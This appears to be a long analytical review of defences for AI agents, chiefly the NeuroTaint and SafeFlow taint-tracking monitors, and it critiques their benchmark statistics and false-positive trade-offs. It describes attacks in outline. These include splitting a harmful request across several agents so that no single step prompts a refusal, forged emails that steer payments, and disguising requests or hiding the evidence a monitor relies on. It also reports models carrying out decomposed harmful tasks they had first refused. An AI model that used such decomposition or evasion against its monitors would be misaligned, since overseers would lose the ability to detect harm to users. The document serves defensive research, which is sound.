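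This last test relies on a prediction instead of rerunning the agent. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) argues that only changing a step and rerunning the agent can establish what caused an outcome. It cites a benchmark on which the best method identified the step responsible for a failure only about 14% of the time. NeuroTaint's yes-or-no question about one source is easier, but LLMs make many mistakes on similar questions. Xu, Cheng and colleagues asked four models directly whether an attacker's text could pass through an LLM call and reach a dangerous function. The models found 39% to 68% of 110 real flows. Recall rose to 88% to 94% when the researchers first established how the output used the input, and then asked a model only about the surrounding code. Assuming that the text always passes through caught all 110 flows, but 69% of the resulting alarms were false.

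The test also has the weakness of removal tests described earlier. If two forged emails both ask for the second payment, removing only one of them changes nothing.

Harmless actions often depend on outside data too, so a test of influence can also produce false positives. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied a related method that scores an action by how much support it gets from the user's request and how much from outside text. In one example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and her account number comes either from the request or from a legitimate lookup. In all 24 such cases they built, the lookup made the same authorised action look more like an attack. On average, using the lookup changed the score more than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one, such as a payment to Mallory. A positive result therefore shows that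 the source influenced the action, but not that the user would object to it.

### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues found no existing benchmark for such flows, so they wrote TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 frameworks (software kits for building agents, such as AutoGen and LangGraph). Half the scenarios contain a real flow from a source to a sink. In most of the others, the agent uses both a source and a sink but nothing passes between them. Cai and colleagues ran the agent on GPT-4.1 mini and compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES.

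| Error | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows missed | 13 of 200 (6.5%) | 92 of 200 (46%) |
| False alarms | 16 of 200 (8%) | 106 of 200 (53%) |

The next table gives recall, the share of real flows found, by the type of evidence needed to find them.

| Evidence needed | Scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact marker | 15 | 100% | 60% |
| Shared text | 45 | 100% | 80% |
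| Similar meaning: reworded text | 45 | 82% | 76% |
| Similar meaning: another session or agent | 30 | 93% | 17% |
| Similar meaning: trusted or unlabelled sources | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| Fragments of a long source | 15 | 100% | 40% |
| Effect on a decision | 40 | 92.5% | 42.5% |

On reworded text, NeuroTaint found 37 flows and FIDES found 34. NeuroTaint's largest gains over FIDES were on flows between sessions or agents, where it found 23 more, and on steered decisions, where it found 20 more. Eight of NeuroTaint's 13 misses were on reworded text, because repeated paraphrasing had weakened the resemblance to the source until it fell below the threshold.

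The 95% Wilson interval for NeuroTaint's miss rate is 3.8% to 10.8%. This interval assumes that the scenarios are independent, but Cai and colleagues made them by adapting a common set of templates to each framework, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### How many alarms would be genuine

Half of TaintBench's scenarios contain a real flow, far more than an operator would expect in ordinary use. If only 1% of runs contained one, about one in ten NeuroTaint alarms would be genuine, as calculated earlier. In 10,000 such runs, FIDES would find 54 of the 100 flows and raise 5,247 false alarms, a precision of 1.0%. That is no better than picking runs at random, because FIDES flagged harmless scenarios almost as often as scenarios with real flows.

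NeuroTaint's figure depends heavily on the kind of harmless runs it is tested on. Of its 16 false alarms, 14 came from scenarios in which the output was on the same topic as the source but did not draw on it, and NeuroTaint flagged every scenario of this type. One more came from the six scenarios in which the model could have produced the content from its own knowledge, and one came from the remaining 180 harmless scenarios. If all harmless runs were like those 180, its precision would be about 63%, although the confidence interval for one alarm in 180 gives a range of about 23% to 91%. A research assistant that reads several pages on one subject would probably produce many of the same-topic cases.

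The low rate on ordinary scenarios may also partly result from the settings. Cai and colleagues mention that "safe-control policies" required a similarity of 0.95 instead of 0.60. If these policies were used for the harmless scenarios, as the name suggests, then NeuroTaint was less sensitive on the runs used to count false alarms than on those used to count misses. An operator could not adjust the threshold this way without knowing in advance which runs are harmless.

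A second check can remove many false alarms. Cai and colleagues gave NeuroTaint's 203 alarms to an LLM and asked which actions a security filter should block. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms, along with eight of the 187 real flows. No false alarms remained in 200 harmless scenarios, though the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.9%. Precision would then be at least 32% if 1% of runs contained a flow. But the LLM was instructed to treat the benchmark's artificial markers as sensitive data, and real traffic would not contain those markers.

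### Whether the comparison is fair to FIDES

FIDES raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks (Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern), which account for 40 of its 92 misses. NeuroTaint found all 40 of these flows, so the logs did contain them.

FIDES may not have recognised the tools that these frameworks use. Cai and colleagues list only browser tools as sources for AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern, and none of the other frameworks use those tools. This doesn't explain the zero for Google ADK, whose source is a web search, because FIDES detected flows from web searches in other frameworks. Cai and colleagues say they gave both systems the same lists of sources and sinks, and they do not explain the zeros in their appendix on the benchmark.

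Excluding the four frameworks, FIDES missed 52 of 160 flows (32.5%) and raised false alarms on 106 of 160 harmless scenarios (66%). The results for the other frameworks are also suspiciously regular. In each of 12 frameworks, FIDES raised exactly eight false alarms on ten harmless scenarios. In AutoGen and LangGraph it raised none, while finding 15 of 20 real flows. These abrupt differences suggest that how the researchers connected FIDES to each framework strongly affected its score.

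Some of the misses are also hard to reconcile with the published design of FIDES, in which rewording cannot remove a label within a session. The TaintBench version missed 11 of the 45 flows of reworded text. It also missed six of the 15 scenarios in which the source's marker appeared unchanged at the sink, which should be the easiest to detect.

TaintBench also scores FIDES, an enforcement system, as a detector. If a policy lets untrusted text into a message body, FIDES correctly allows the call, but TaintBench counts an unreported flow. The false alarms also don't measure how often FIDES would block harmless work. Cai and colleagues say their baseline treats a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of a flow. In practice, FIDES can often avoid blocking such a path by hiding the source's text in a variable.

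NeuroTaint's designers also wrote the benchmark, and several of its categories match NeuroTaint's stages, including the marker and the fragments. As precautions, two of them independently reviewed all 400 scenario templates, and they decided on the correct answers before comparing the systems. But a test written by another group might include flows that none of the stages was designed to find.

NeuroTaint and FIDES perform almost identically on two older benchmarks written by other researchers. On the standard version of InjecAgent, a set of injection attacks on agents with tools, NeuroTaint found 98.9% of unsafe cases and FIDES 98.5%, and neither raised a false alarm. On the 79 ToolEmu cases that Cai and colleagues kept, both had a recall of 97.4% and a precision of 62.3%, which corresponds to 38 unsafe cases found, one missed and 23 false alarms for each.

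These benchmarks label unsafe actions, not flows. In a typical attack, the agent reads untrusted text and then takes a harmful action, so following the path from source to sink gives the same answer as comparing the content. When untrusted text leads to a harmless action, both systems report the flow, and the benchmark counts each report as a false alarm. To distinguish the systems, a benchmark needs scenarios where a source and a sink appear without a flow, or where the flow passes through memory. TaintBench has many of both. FIDES flagged more than half of TaintBench's harmless scenarios but raised no false alarms on InjecAgent, which suggests that InjecAgent has few harmless cases of this kind.

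### Flows that a stronger agent prevents

NeuroTaint's measured recall depends on the model that runs the agent. It was 93.5% with GPT-4.1 mini and 90.5% with GPT-4.1, but only 52.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.7% with Claude Opus 4.6.

As noted earlier, Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to attacks that the stronger models stopped before the sink, which TaintBench still counts as missed flows. If r is the share of intended flows that actually occur, and NeuroTaint raises no alarm when a flow doesn't occur, then

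measured recall = r × recall on the flows that occurred.

If NeuroTaint still found 93.5% of the flows that occurred with Claude Opus 4.6, r would be 54.7 ÷ 93.5 = 59%, and the agent would have prevented the other 41% of flows. The formula alone can't confirm this, because measured recall would also be 54.7% if every flow occurred and NeuroTaint missed almost half of them. It might miss more flows with a stronger model if, for instance, that model reworded the source more thoroughly.

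The results for FIDES favour the first explanation. Its recall fell from 54.0% to 29.5%, so it kept 55% of its original recall, close to the 59% that NeuroTaint kept. More thorough rewording should have affected NeuroTaint more than FIDES, because NeuroTaint compares texts and this version of FIDES mainly follows paths. If many of the flows never occurred, we would expect a similar drop in both.

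Measuring the false negative rate properly requires checking each log for whether the flow took place and excluding the runs in which it did not. Cai and colleagues' reviewers looked at representative logs as well as the templates, but the scores use the intended answers throughout. So even with GPT-4.1 mini, some of NeuroTaint's 13 misses may be attacks that the agent ignored.

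## Both error rates in SafeFlow's tests of multi-agent workflows

NeuroTaint looks for text from outsiders that reaches a sink. SafeFlow, which Dai and colleagues released in July 2026, also covers harmful requests from users, particularly those that a team of agents splits into steps that each look harmless. For example, one agent reads a settings file, another rewrites part of it, and a third sends an email, and no single step gives an agent reason to refuse.

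Models refuse less often when they see only part of a task. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet consistently refused tasks when it operated a computer alone, but almost never when an orchestrating agent had split the work into subtasks. Its refusals nearly always came at the first step, when it first saw the task. In *SafeArena*, Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025) had a person split up 49 harmful web tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused. The model carried out all 49, after an average of 1.26 attempts each.

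### From request to verdict

Dai and colleagues explain SafeFlow with the request "Read the ssh config, extract the token, and email it to me." The file holds settings for logging in to other computers, and the token works like a password. SafeFlow handles the request in five stages:

1. Annotation. Pattern matching, information about the tools and an LLM together label the request. This one gets `SENSITIVE_READ`, `CREDENTIAL_ACCESS` and `EXTERNAL_SEND`, each with the words that justify it.
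2. Planning. An LLM divides the request into three subtasks: fetch the file, rewrite the token, and send the email.
3. Propagation. Fixed rules build a graph of the subtasks, messages and tool calls, and copy the labels along every link. Rewording the token does not remove its labels.
4. Context reconstruction. For each step, an LLM fills in a form with a summary, the active labels and quoted evidence. Agent A reads the file and passes the token to agent B, which rewrites it for agent C. Agent C prepares the email, but SafeFlow holds it back.
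5. Validation. Fixed rules examine the whole graph and find that a credential would leave the system, which the policy forbids. SafeFlow blocks the email and reports the path that led to it.

SafeFlow releases a held action only if the task needs it, the user has authorised its target, and the action matches no forbidden path. The LLM can supply evidence for these checks but cannot release an action itself. Its mistakes can still affect the decision, because the rules use the labels and evidence it provides, which can vary between runs.

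The example also shows that SafeFlow, unlike most of the defences described earlier, does not trust the user's request. Its labels record kinds of risk, so a request can receive them even when no outsider is involved. An administrator who wanted this file in their own inbox might write the same sentence. Whether blocking the email is a false positive depends on what the administrator is allowed to do, which the labels do not record.

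### Four benchmarks, adapted for teams

Dai and colleagues took 110 harmful cases from each of four benchmarks, all written for single agents:

- *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) has 400 attack tasks, such as permanently deleting a customer database. An attack counts as successful if the agent uses the attacker's tools.
- AgentHarm, by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), consists of openly malicious requests, each with a benign counterpart. In one, the user wants a forged passport from the dark web. In its counterpart, the user wants to report a lost passport to a consulate.
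- RedCode, by Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), asks agents to run risky code, such as code that deletes a system's password file. Scripts then inspect the system to see whether the damage occurred.
- SafeArena has 250 pairs of web tasks. In one pair, the agent sends a shop owner either a blackmail threat or thanks for a discount.

The choice of how to divide each task among several agents affects how well the harm is hidden. *architecture matters for multi agent security* describes one such division, in which RedCode's code-writing tasks pass through separate design, coding, review and testing roles.

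Adaptation also seems to have made some tasks easier. GPT-4o completed 34.4% of SafeArena's safe tasks in the original test, while the undefended system in Dai and colleagues' version completed 95.2%. That system ran on a different model, DeepSeek, but a gap this large suggests that the tasks changed too. Dai and colleagues also needed another source for their benign RedCode tasks, because Guo and colleagues discarded benign code when they built RedCode.

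The undefended system was SafeAgents, a framework from *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025). Dai and colleagues compared it with SafeFlow and three other defences: GuardAgent, AegisLLM and AutoDefense. Those three judge the prompt and the action an agent is about to take. SafeFlow also uses the plan, the messages between agents and the record of earlier steps. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of SafeFlow's method from that of having more information.

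### Results for harmful requests

The table compares task completion and attack success with no defence and with SafeFlow, using its default set of seven labels.

| Benchmark | TCR, undefended | TCR, SafeFlow | ASR, undefended | ASR, SafeFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 96.5% | 92.4% | 71.8% | 11.8% |
| AgentHarm | 94.8% | 90.1% | 62.7% | 12.7% |
| RedCode | 93.6% | 88.9% | 68.2% | 9.1% |
| SafeArena | 95.2% | 90.8% | 74.5% | 17.3% |
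| Average | 95.0% | 90.6% | 69.3% | 12.7% |

Across the four benchmarks, 56 of 440 harmful workflows (12.7%) succeeded against SafeFlow, with a 95% Wilson interval of 9.9% to 16.2%. GuardAgent, the best of the other defences, let through 121 (27.5%), while AegisLLM let through 132 (30.0%) and AutoDefense 201 (45.7%). The gap between SafeFlow and GuardAgent is too large to be due to chance if the cases are independent, but they are not entirely independent. For example, RedCode's execution cases cover only 25 scenarios, so a sample of 110 must contain many variations on the same few risks.

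The false negative rate is higher than 12.7% (56 of 440 workflows), because only 305 of the 440 ended in harm with no defence. If the 56 workflows that got past SafeFlow are among those 305, SafeFlow missed 18% of the workflows it needed to stop.

On ASB, SafeFlow's policy may have benefited from information about which tools were the attacker's. An ASB attack succeeds when the agent uses one of these tools, and SafeFlow's rules for ASB hold back "protected target-tool actions", which they identify partly from information about the tools. Dai and colleagues state that SafeFlow received no correct answers or hidden benchmark data. If the tool information still marked the attacker's tools as special, the ASB result would be little evidence of how SafeFlow handles unmarked tools.

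Attack success against SafeFlow rose to 19–32% when attackers disguised their requests, and to 21–25% when they tried to hide the evidence SafeFlow relies on. The other defences did worse in both tests.

### False positives and lost tasks

SafeFlow's false positive rate averages 5.9%. Subtracting the undefended system's 1.4%, which no defence caused, leaves about 4.5 points that SafeFlow added.

Task completion fell by the same amount, from 95.0% to 90.6%, which suggests that nearly every wrong block made the task fail. In the invented test earlier, by contrast, the agent found another way to finish a third of the tasks in which the defence had wrongly blocked it. SafeFlow's design makes recovery less likely because the check comes after the agents have done the rest of the work. The two drops could also match by coincidence, since both are averages, and ruling that out would require a log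 of individual runs.

A false positive rate of 5.9% is low for a defence that stops this many attacks, but most of SafeFlow's blocks would be wrong in ordinary use. If 1% of workflows were going to cause harm and SafeFlow stopped 82% of those, about one block in eight would be correct.

Dai and colleagues do not give the number of benign runs in their evaluation protocol, so nobody can calculate a confidence interval for the false positive rate. The interval would be 4.1% to 8.5% with 440 runs and about 3% to 12% with 110. The published rates are inconsistent with one benign run for each harmful case, which would be 110 per benchmark. SafeFlow's completion rate on SafeArena is 90.8%, but 99 completed tasks out of 110 would give 90.0% and 100 would give 90.9%. Either the benign set had a different size, or the rates combine repeated runs.

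### Paired success that nobody seems to have counted

Dai and colleagues define paired success by whether both tasks in a matched pair come out right. Yet in all 20 cells of their main table (five systems on four benchmarks), the published figure equals

TCR × (1 − ASR)

to within 0.1 percentage points. The next table gives this product for SafeFlow, along with the range that paired success could take given the same two rates. The lower limit is TCR − ASR, which applies when no pair has both failures. The upper limit is the smaller of TCR and 1 − ASR.

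| Benchmark | TCR × (1 − ASR) | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| ASB | 81.5% | 80.6–88.2% |
| AgentHarm | 78.7% | 77.4–87.3% |
| RedCode | 80.8% | 79.8–88.9% |
| SafeArena | 75.1% | 73.5–82.7% |

Multiplying the rates gives the right answer only if the two outcomes are independent, meaning that a benign task's failure doesn't change the probability that the paired harmful task gets through. Even then, a real count would rarely equal the product, because chance alone would usually move the count by about one pair, and one pair out of 110 is 0.9 percentage points. Twenty figures that all match the product to within 0.1 points are therefore not plausible as counts from samples of this size.

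Every attack success rate in SafeFlow's column corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 110 (13, 14, 10 and 19), but the paired success rates do not. A paired rate of 81.5% on ASB, for example, would require 89.65 pairs. For this reason too, Dai and colleagues probably calculated the paired rates from the other two. *Agent Security Bench* uses the same formula but states it openly, under the name Net Resilient Performance.

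The original SafeArena results show how misleading the product can be. GPT-4o completed 34.4% of the safe tasks and 22.8% of the harmful ones, so the product (0.344 × 0.772) would give a paired success of 26.6%. But Tur and colleagues scored the tasks in pairs, and when GPT-4o completed the safe task in a pair, it also completed the harmful one about 68% of the time. It therefore did the safe task and not the harmful one in only about 11% of pairs. The two outcomes were strongly linked because an agent that can post a friendly message on a website can usually post an abusive one too.

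SafeFlow's figures cannot be far off, since its agents completed over 90% of benign tasks and the possible ranges are narrow. But the product of the two success rates doesn't show what kind of mistake SafeFlow makes. If it blocked anything that mentions credentials, it would stop both the theft of a password and a harmless question about passwords. A missed attack and a blocked harmless task would then never fall in the same pair, and paired success would be at the bottom of its range. If its errors came mostly from workflows that were confusing and poorly recorded, both failures would tend to fall in the same pairs, and paired success would be nearer the top. An operator would fix these two problems in different ways.

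The ranges also weaken one comparison, because GuardAgent's rates on SafeArena allow a paired success of 63.2% to 76.4%, which overlaps with SafeFlow's range. SafeFlow still beats GuardAgent there on both completion and attack success, but the paired column adds no further evidence. A recount looks impossible, because Dai and colleagues write that they did not keep paired outputs for individual cases. They give this as the reason their significance test treats the systems as unrelated samples.

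### How much comes from following the workflow

Dai and colleagues attribute SafeFlow's advantage to its ability to connect steps that look harmless on their own. To check this, they had an LLM sort the cases into prompt-local ones, where a single step contains enough evidence of the harm, and cross-agent ones, where the evidence is spread over several steps. The table shows attack success averaged over the four benchmarks.

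| System | Prompt-local | Cross-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67% | 72% |
| GuardAgent | 25% | 30% |
| SafeFlow | 11% | 14% |

SafeFlow's lead over GuardAgent is about 14 points on prompt-local cases and 16 on cross-agent ones. If most of the benefit came from connecting steps, the lead should be much larger on cross-agent cases. Much of the benefit may instead come from labelling the original request and holding back every irreversible action, which works in both groups.

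The harmful requests in these benchmarks are easy to recognise. AgentHarm's are explicitly malicious, and Tur and colleagues list the explicit intent of their tasks as a limitation. They suggest harder cases, such as a request to delete all of one person's forum posts, which could be legitimate moderation or spite. Few requests in the four benchmarks are that ambiguous, so we can learn little from the results about how SafeFlow would handle such cases.

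Dai and colleagues' ablations, which removed one component at a time, support their explanation better. Removing planning and propagation raised attack success more than any other removal on all four benchmarks, with the largest increases on RedCode and SafeArena. In that test, the final check still received every tool call and held action, but no labels linking them. In a separate audit of 86 harmful workflows whose individual steps looked acceptable, SafeFlow blocked 68 (79%) after assembling the whole graph. It blocked the largest share of workflows involving stolen credentials (28 of 32) and the smallest share of those involving code execution (19 of 26).

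Another experiment varied how much of the workflow the LLM could see during context reconstruction. With only the current step visible, it recovered the path from source to sink in 63.5% of harmful workflows, and 25.4% of attacks succeeded. With everything upstream visible, it recovered 89.2% of the paths, and attack success fell to 12.4%. The extra context thus reduced false negatives while hardly changing false positives or completion.

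When the LLM could see only the current step, SafeFlow still achieved about three-quarters of the reduction in attack success that it achieved with full context. Labels continued to travel between the agents in this version, so most of the protection does not depend on the LLM reading earlier steps. With full context, 12.4% of harmful workflows succeeded, but SafeFlow failed to recover the path in only 10.8%, so at least some attacks succeeded even though it had recovered the path.

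SafeFlow's result does not depend much on which model does the labelling and reconstruction. Average attack success ranged from 8.0% to 12.7% across six models, and the main results use the model with the highest rate. Dai and colleagues conclude that the gain does not come from an unusually strict model. But they report only attack success for this comparison, and a model could reach 8.0% by attaching risk labels to more requests overall, including harmless ones.

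### A missing link, a missed label and missing permission

Dai and colleagues describe three ways in which SafeFlow goes wrong. Two cause false negatives and one causes false positives.

If the system fails to record that one step led to another, the graph splits into separate pieces. The validator then checks a file read and an email as unrelated steps, finds each acceptable, and lets the email go out. The rule against sending credentials is correct, but the validator can't apply it without a recorded path from the file to the email. SafeFlow reconstructed an average of 1.3 steps in the harmful workflows it released, compared with 3.2 in those it blocked. Incomplete records could explain this difference, but so could the released workflows being shorter.

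To prevent such gaps, SafeFlow requires every tool call to pass through a trusted wrapper that records which agent made it and which earlier step it came from. SafeFlow is also meant to withhold a high-impact action if its history is disconnected. That rule should block the missed email, provided the system notices the gap, but it would also block harmless emails with equally poor records. SafeFlow still cannot detect a component that bypasses the wrapper.

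In the second kind of failure, the graph is complete but the annotation stage misses the risk. Suppose a user refers to a password as "the thing we use to get into the server". If neither the patterns nor the LLM identifies this as a credential, the source gets no label, so no label propagates to the email and no later stage can restore the connection. Dai and colleagues recommend adding more patterns and sending uncertain cases to review, which would catch more of these requests but also cause more interruptions.

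False positives arise when authorisation data is missing. For example, a helpdesk assistant might have to email an employee a guide to changing passwords. Pattern matching attaches the credential label because of the word "passwords", the email tool adds the label for external sending, and the combination looks like a leak. SafeFlow holds the email unless it has a record that the task requires it and that the employee may receive it. How often this happens depends on how completely an organisation records its permissions, so the 5.9% measured on benchmark tasks may not apply to a company with less complete records.

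## The number of policy labels and its effect on blocking and utility

An administrator can add labels to SafeFlow's policy to catch more attacks, but each new label can also make it block harmless work. Dai and colleagues measured both effects by running SafeFlow with four, seven, 10 and 14 labels. Going from four labels to seven stopped many more attacks with few extra false positives, while going from 10 to 14 stopped few more attacks and added more false positives than the earlier increase had. This appears to be the only published experiment that varies the number of labels in a taint tracker for agents.

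### The labels in each schema

The table sorts the labels by their role in a workflow. Hard sinks are actions that SafeFlow holds back until its final check.

| Role | Default seven labels | Added to make 10 | Added to make 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | `SENSITIVE_READ`, `CREDENTIAL_ACCESS` | `AGGREGATION_RISK`, `REIDENTIFICATION_RISK`, `COVERT_CHANNEL` | `IDENTITY_IMPERSONATION` |
| Hard sink | `EXTERNAL_SEND`, `PRIVILEGED_EXEC`, `CODE_EXEC`, `DESTRUCTIVE_WRITE` | None | `FINANCIAL_TRANSFER`, `ACCESS_CONTROL_CHANGE`, `PUBLIC_PUBLICATION` |
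| Control | `PROMPT_OVERRIDE` | None | None |

A source label leads to a block only if the labelled data reaches a sink. A hard-sink label is stricter because every action of that kind must wait for evidence that it is needed and authorised. The control label protects the planning and routing components from untrusted text.

The 10-label schema adds three sources. `AGGREGATION_RISK` covers facts about a person that are harmless separately but not together, `REIDENTIFICATION_RISK` covers attempts to identify people in anonymised records, and `COVERT_CHANNEL` covers restricted content hidden in places such as file names or formatting.

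The 14-label schema mostly adds sinks. With it, SafeFlow would hold payment of the October invoice until it had validated the account, the amount and the authorisation. The new labels also affect the earlier ones, because the three rules that came with the 10-label schema all mention public publication, which gets its own label only in the 14-label schema.

Dai and colleagues describe the four-label schema only as "a reduced policy". If its labels are a subset of the default seven, it could be any of 35 combinations, which would not all perform alike. A policy without `CODE_EXEC`, for instance, would probably do worst on RedCode, the benchmark of risky code.

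### What each step gained and cost

SafeFlow tested the four schemas on the same 440 harmful cases as its main results. The last row shows a variant in which only some labels could pass between agents.

| Schema | TCR | FPR | ASR | Paired success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 labels | 88.7% | 5.4% | 22.1% | 71.5% |
| 7 labels | 90.6% | 5.9% | 12.7% | 79.0% |
| 10 labels | 91.2% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 80.7% |
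| 14 labels | 91.5% | 7.4% | 8.9% | 81.3% |
| 7 labels, partial propagation | 88.7% | 6.3% | 22.8% | 69.4% |

The next table applies the expected-cost formula to each step, assuming 1% of requests are harmful. The last column again shows how many false blocks one missed attack must outweigh.

| Step | Fall in ASR (points) | Rise in FPR (points) | Cost ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence to 4 labels | 47.2 | 4.0 | 8 |
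| 4 to 7 labels | 9.4 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 7 to 10 labels | 2.3 | 0.2 | 9 |
| 10 to 14 labels | 1.5 | 1.3 | 86 |

Most of the protection appears at the step that adds the first four labels, but that step also adds the rest of SafeFlow, including its practice of holding back irreversible actions. The improvement therefore cannot be attributed to the labels alone.

The last step wrongly blocks far more harmless workflows per attack stopped than the others. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, it would stop one or two more attacks and wrongly block about 129 more harmless workflows. That could still be worthwhile. The ratio of 120 in the earlier invoice example would justify all 14 labels, but at a ratio of 50, the operator should stop at 10. The share of harmful requests matters just as much. If it were 5% instead of 1%, the last step would need a ratio of only about 16.

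An operator should also look at each step separately. Moving directly from seven labels to 14 needs a ratio of 39, but this is an average, and the first three new labels bring more than half of the benefit with a much smaller loss of utility.

### How firm the differences are

The fall in attack success from four labels to seven is too large to attribute to chance. The further falls at 10 and 14 labels are less certain, because the 95% Wilson intervals for seven, 10 and 14 labels overlap. The intervals are 18.4% to 26.2% for four labels, 9.9% to 16.2% for seven, 7.9% to 13.7% for 10, and 6.6% to 11.9% for 14.

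All the schemas faced the same cases, so their performance could differ even though their intervals overlap. About 46 attacks succeeded against 10 labels and 39 against 14. If the larger schema stopped seven of those 46 and let no new ones through, chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 2% of the time. If it stopped 20 and let through 13 others, chance could easily explain the difference. Either is possible, since the LLM that attaches labels can behave differently from run to run. Dai and colleagues did not keep the outcomes of individual cases, which would be needed to tell which happened.

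The false positive rates are even less certain because the number of benign runs is unknown. If there were 440, the three increases would amount to about two, one and six runs. Rounding alone could put the ratio for the step from seven to 10 labels between 4 and 14, so there is no good reason to think that this step was a worse trade-off than the one before it. The step from 10 to 14 labels stands out, but its ratio of 86 may depend on about six runs.

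### Number or content

The experiment also changed more than the number of labels, because each new label came with its own patterns for recognising a risk, link to particular tools, and rule for blocking or releasing an action.

If an administrator splits `CREDENTIAL_ACCESS` into one label for passwords and one for access keys, and gives both the old rule, the schema grows to eight labels. The rules still block the same workflows, unless the LLM makes different mistakes when it chooses from a longer list. The number of labels by itself can therefore affect the results only through labelling errors, and any other effect comes from what the labels cover.

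The number of labels alone also doesn't explain the false positive rates well. If each label caused wrong blocks independently and at the same rate, doubling the labels from seven to 14 would raise the FPR from 5.9% to about 11%, but it rose only to 7.4%. The kind of label may matter more. The first three labels added are all sources, which have no effect until their data reaches a sink. Three of the next four are hard sinks, so payments, permission changes and public posts all have to wait for evidence. This could explain why false positives rose more at the last step, though the experiment cannot confirm this.

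The benefit of a label also depends on which attacks the test includes. `FINANCIAL_TRANSFER` can reduce attack success only if some of the attacks involve payments. If the researchers had chosen the extra labels after seeing which attacks got past the first seven, the results would overstate how much they would help on other tests. A better experiment would add labels one at a time, in several orders, and record which label caused each block.

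*ToolFence* (2026) describes a system that grants an agent permission for specific tool calls, and tests the effect of adding four conditions to each grant one at a time. In order, the conditions fix the tool, where its arguments may come from, and the stage of the task, and limit how often the agent may use the grant. With only the first condition, 89% of unauthorised calls got through on both AgentDojo's banking tasks and cases from *Agent Security Bench*. With all four, the share fell to 6% on the banking tasks and 0% on the *Agent Security Bench* cases, which shows that the choice of attacks can determine the result. All 227 legitimate calls passed regardless of how many conditions applied.

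The last two conditions stopped 226 of the 285 unauthorised calls, apparently a large gain in security with no downside. But the researchers had added wrong-stage and repeated calls to the test set themselves. With fewer such calls, the same conditions would have looked much less useful.

### Completion and paired success

In SafeFlow's results, task completion rises from 88.7% to 91.5% as the number of labels increases, although the false positive rate rises too. This is hard to explain, because more wrong blocks would normally mean more failed tasks.

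Subtracting the FPR from the share of failed tasks gives the minimum share that failed for reasons other than a false positive. This share is 5.9% with four labels, 3.5% with seven, 2.7% with 10 and 1.1% with 14, compared with 3.6% for the undefended system. SafeFlow therefore seems to have fewer of these other failures than the undefended system when it uses 14 labels, and more when it uses four.

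Recovery after a wrong block does not explain the whole pattern. If ordinary failures stayed at 3.6%, about a third of the wrongly blocked runs would have to recover with 14 labels, but almost none with seven. With four labels, no recovery rate could account for the result, because extra failures outnumber wrong blocks. Dai and colleagues do not explain the rise in completion.

With each larger schema, the agent completes more tasks and the defence stops more attacks, but false blocks also increase. An operator who counts only lost tasks would miss this trade-off and conclude that each larger schema is better in every way.

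The published paired success rate for 14 labels is 81.3%. If it comes from the same runs as the other rates, it must be wrong, because it cannot be lower than TCR − ASR, which is 82.6%. The paired success rates therefore cannot help in choosing between 10 labels and 14.

### Labels that do not travel

In the partial-propagation variant, SafeFlow had all seven labels, but only three could pass between agents or remain after a rewrite. The other four stayed at the step where SafeFlow attached them. Attack success rose from 12.7% to 22.8%, about the same rate as with the four-label schema.

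The earlier request to email a token from a settings file illustrates the problem if the credential label is one of the four that cannot propagate.

1. Agent A reads the file, and SafeFlow attaches `CREDENTIAL_ACCESS` to that step.
2. Agent A passes the token to agent B, which rewrites it. The label stays behind.
3. Agent C prepares the email, and the email tool adds `EXTERNAL_SEND`.
4. The validator looks for a path from a credential to an external send. It finds an external send with no credential behind it, so the rule does not apply.

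A label that cannot propagate between steps protects cross-step flows no better than a label missing from the schema. It can still help when the source and the sink occur in the same step.

Some labels need to propagate more than others. A sink label, for example, can start at the sink because the tool call supplies it. If the three propagating labels had been the two source labels and `PROMPT_OVERRIDE`, the rule against sending credentials would have kept working. Dai and colleagues do not name the three, so their result shows that restricting propagation can cause harm but not which labels were responsible.

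This variant is worse than full propagation on every measure, so no weighting of false positives against false negatives would favour it. Its FPR is slightly higher, at 6.3% compared with 5.9%, although fewer labels reach the sinks. With 440 benign runs, that difference would be only about two runs.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* reports a similar result for PACT, a monitor that checks the origin of each argument in a tool call. With its tracking of origins across steps turned off, PACT still allowed every harmless task in a controlled test, but the share of attacks it blocked fell from 100% to 80%.

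Dropping labels is less risky if the system first checks whether they matter, as Sightline does. The integrity policy missed none of the 34 attack calls in the agent test by Xu and colleagues, but with so few calls, the true miss rate could be as high as 10%.

### Other meanings of "more labels"

In some systems, the number of possible labels is a poor guide to how complicated the policy is. Microsoft's Agent Framework gives each piece of content one of two integrity labels and one of three confidentiality labels (public, private or user-identity), for six combinations. Labels that list permitted readers have far more possible values, since ten people can form 1,024 different groups. *APPA* (2026) describes a design that covers all 1,024 groups with one rule, which checks whether everyone in a message's audience is a permitted reader. SafeFlow, by contrast, needs a separate rule for each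 new label.

A label can also be a set of categories, such as the types of private data that Zhong and colleagues track. With more categories, a set can be slightly wrong in more ways.

"More labels" can also mean applying the same labels more often. Gregory and colleagues simulate tasks of 20 tool calls with only two labels, low and high sensitivity, and vary how many of the calls introduce the high label. They also vary the number of agents from five to 20. Adding agents reduced the share of calls carrying the high label, because each agent's memory acts as a separate compartment, but it also adds links to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190.

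A fourth meaning is finer placement, where the system labels smaller pieces of data. In the thesis *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, Ntousakis (2026) describes a coarse design in which each tool has one label for what it reads and one for what it writes, each either high or low. Neither high nor low is always the right read label for a GitHub tool that can read both public and private files. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool report the sensitivity of each file or splitting the tool in two, and acknowledges that two levels may be too few for complex uses.

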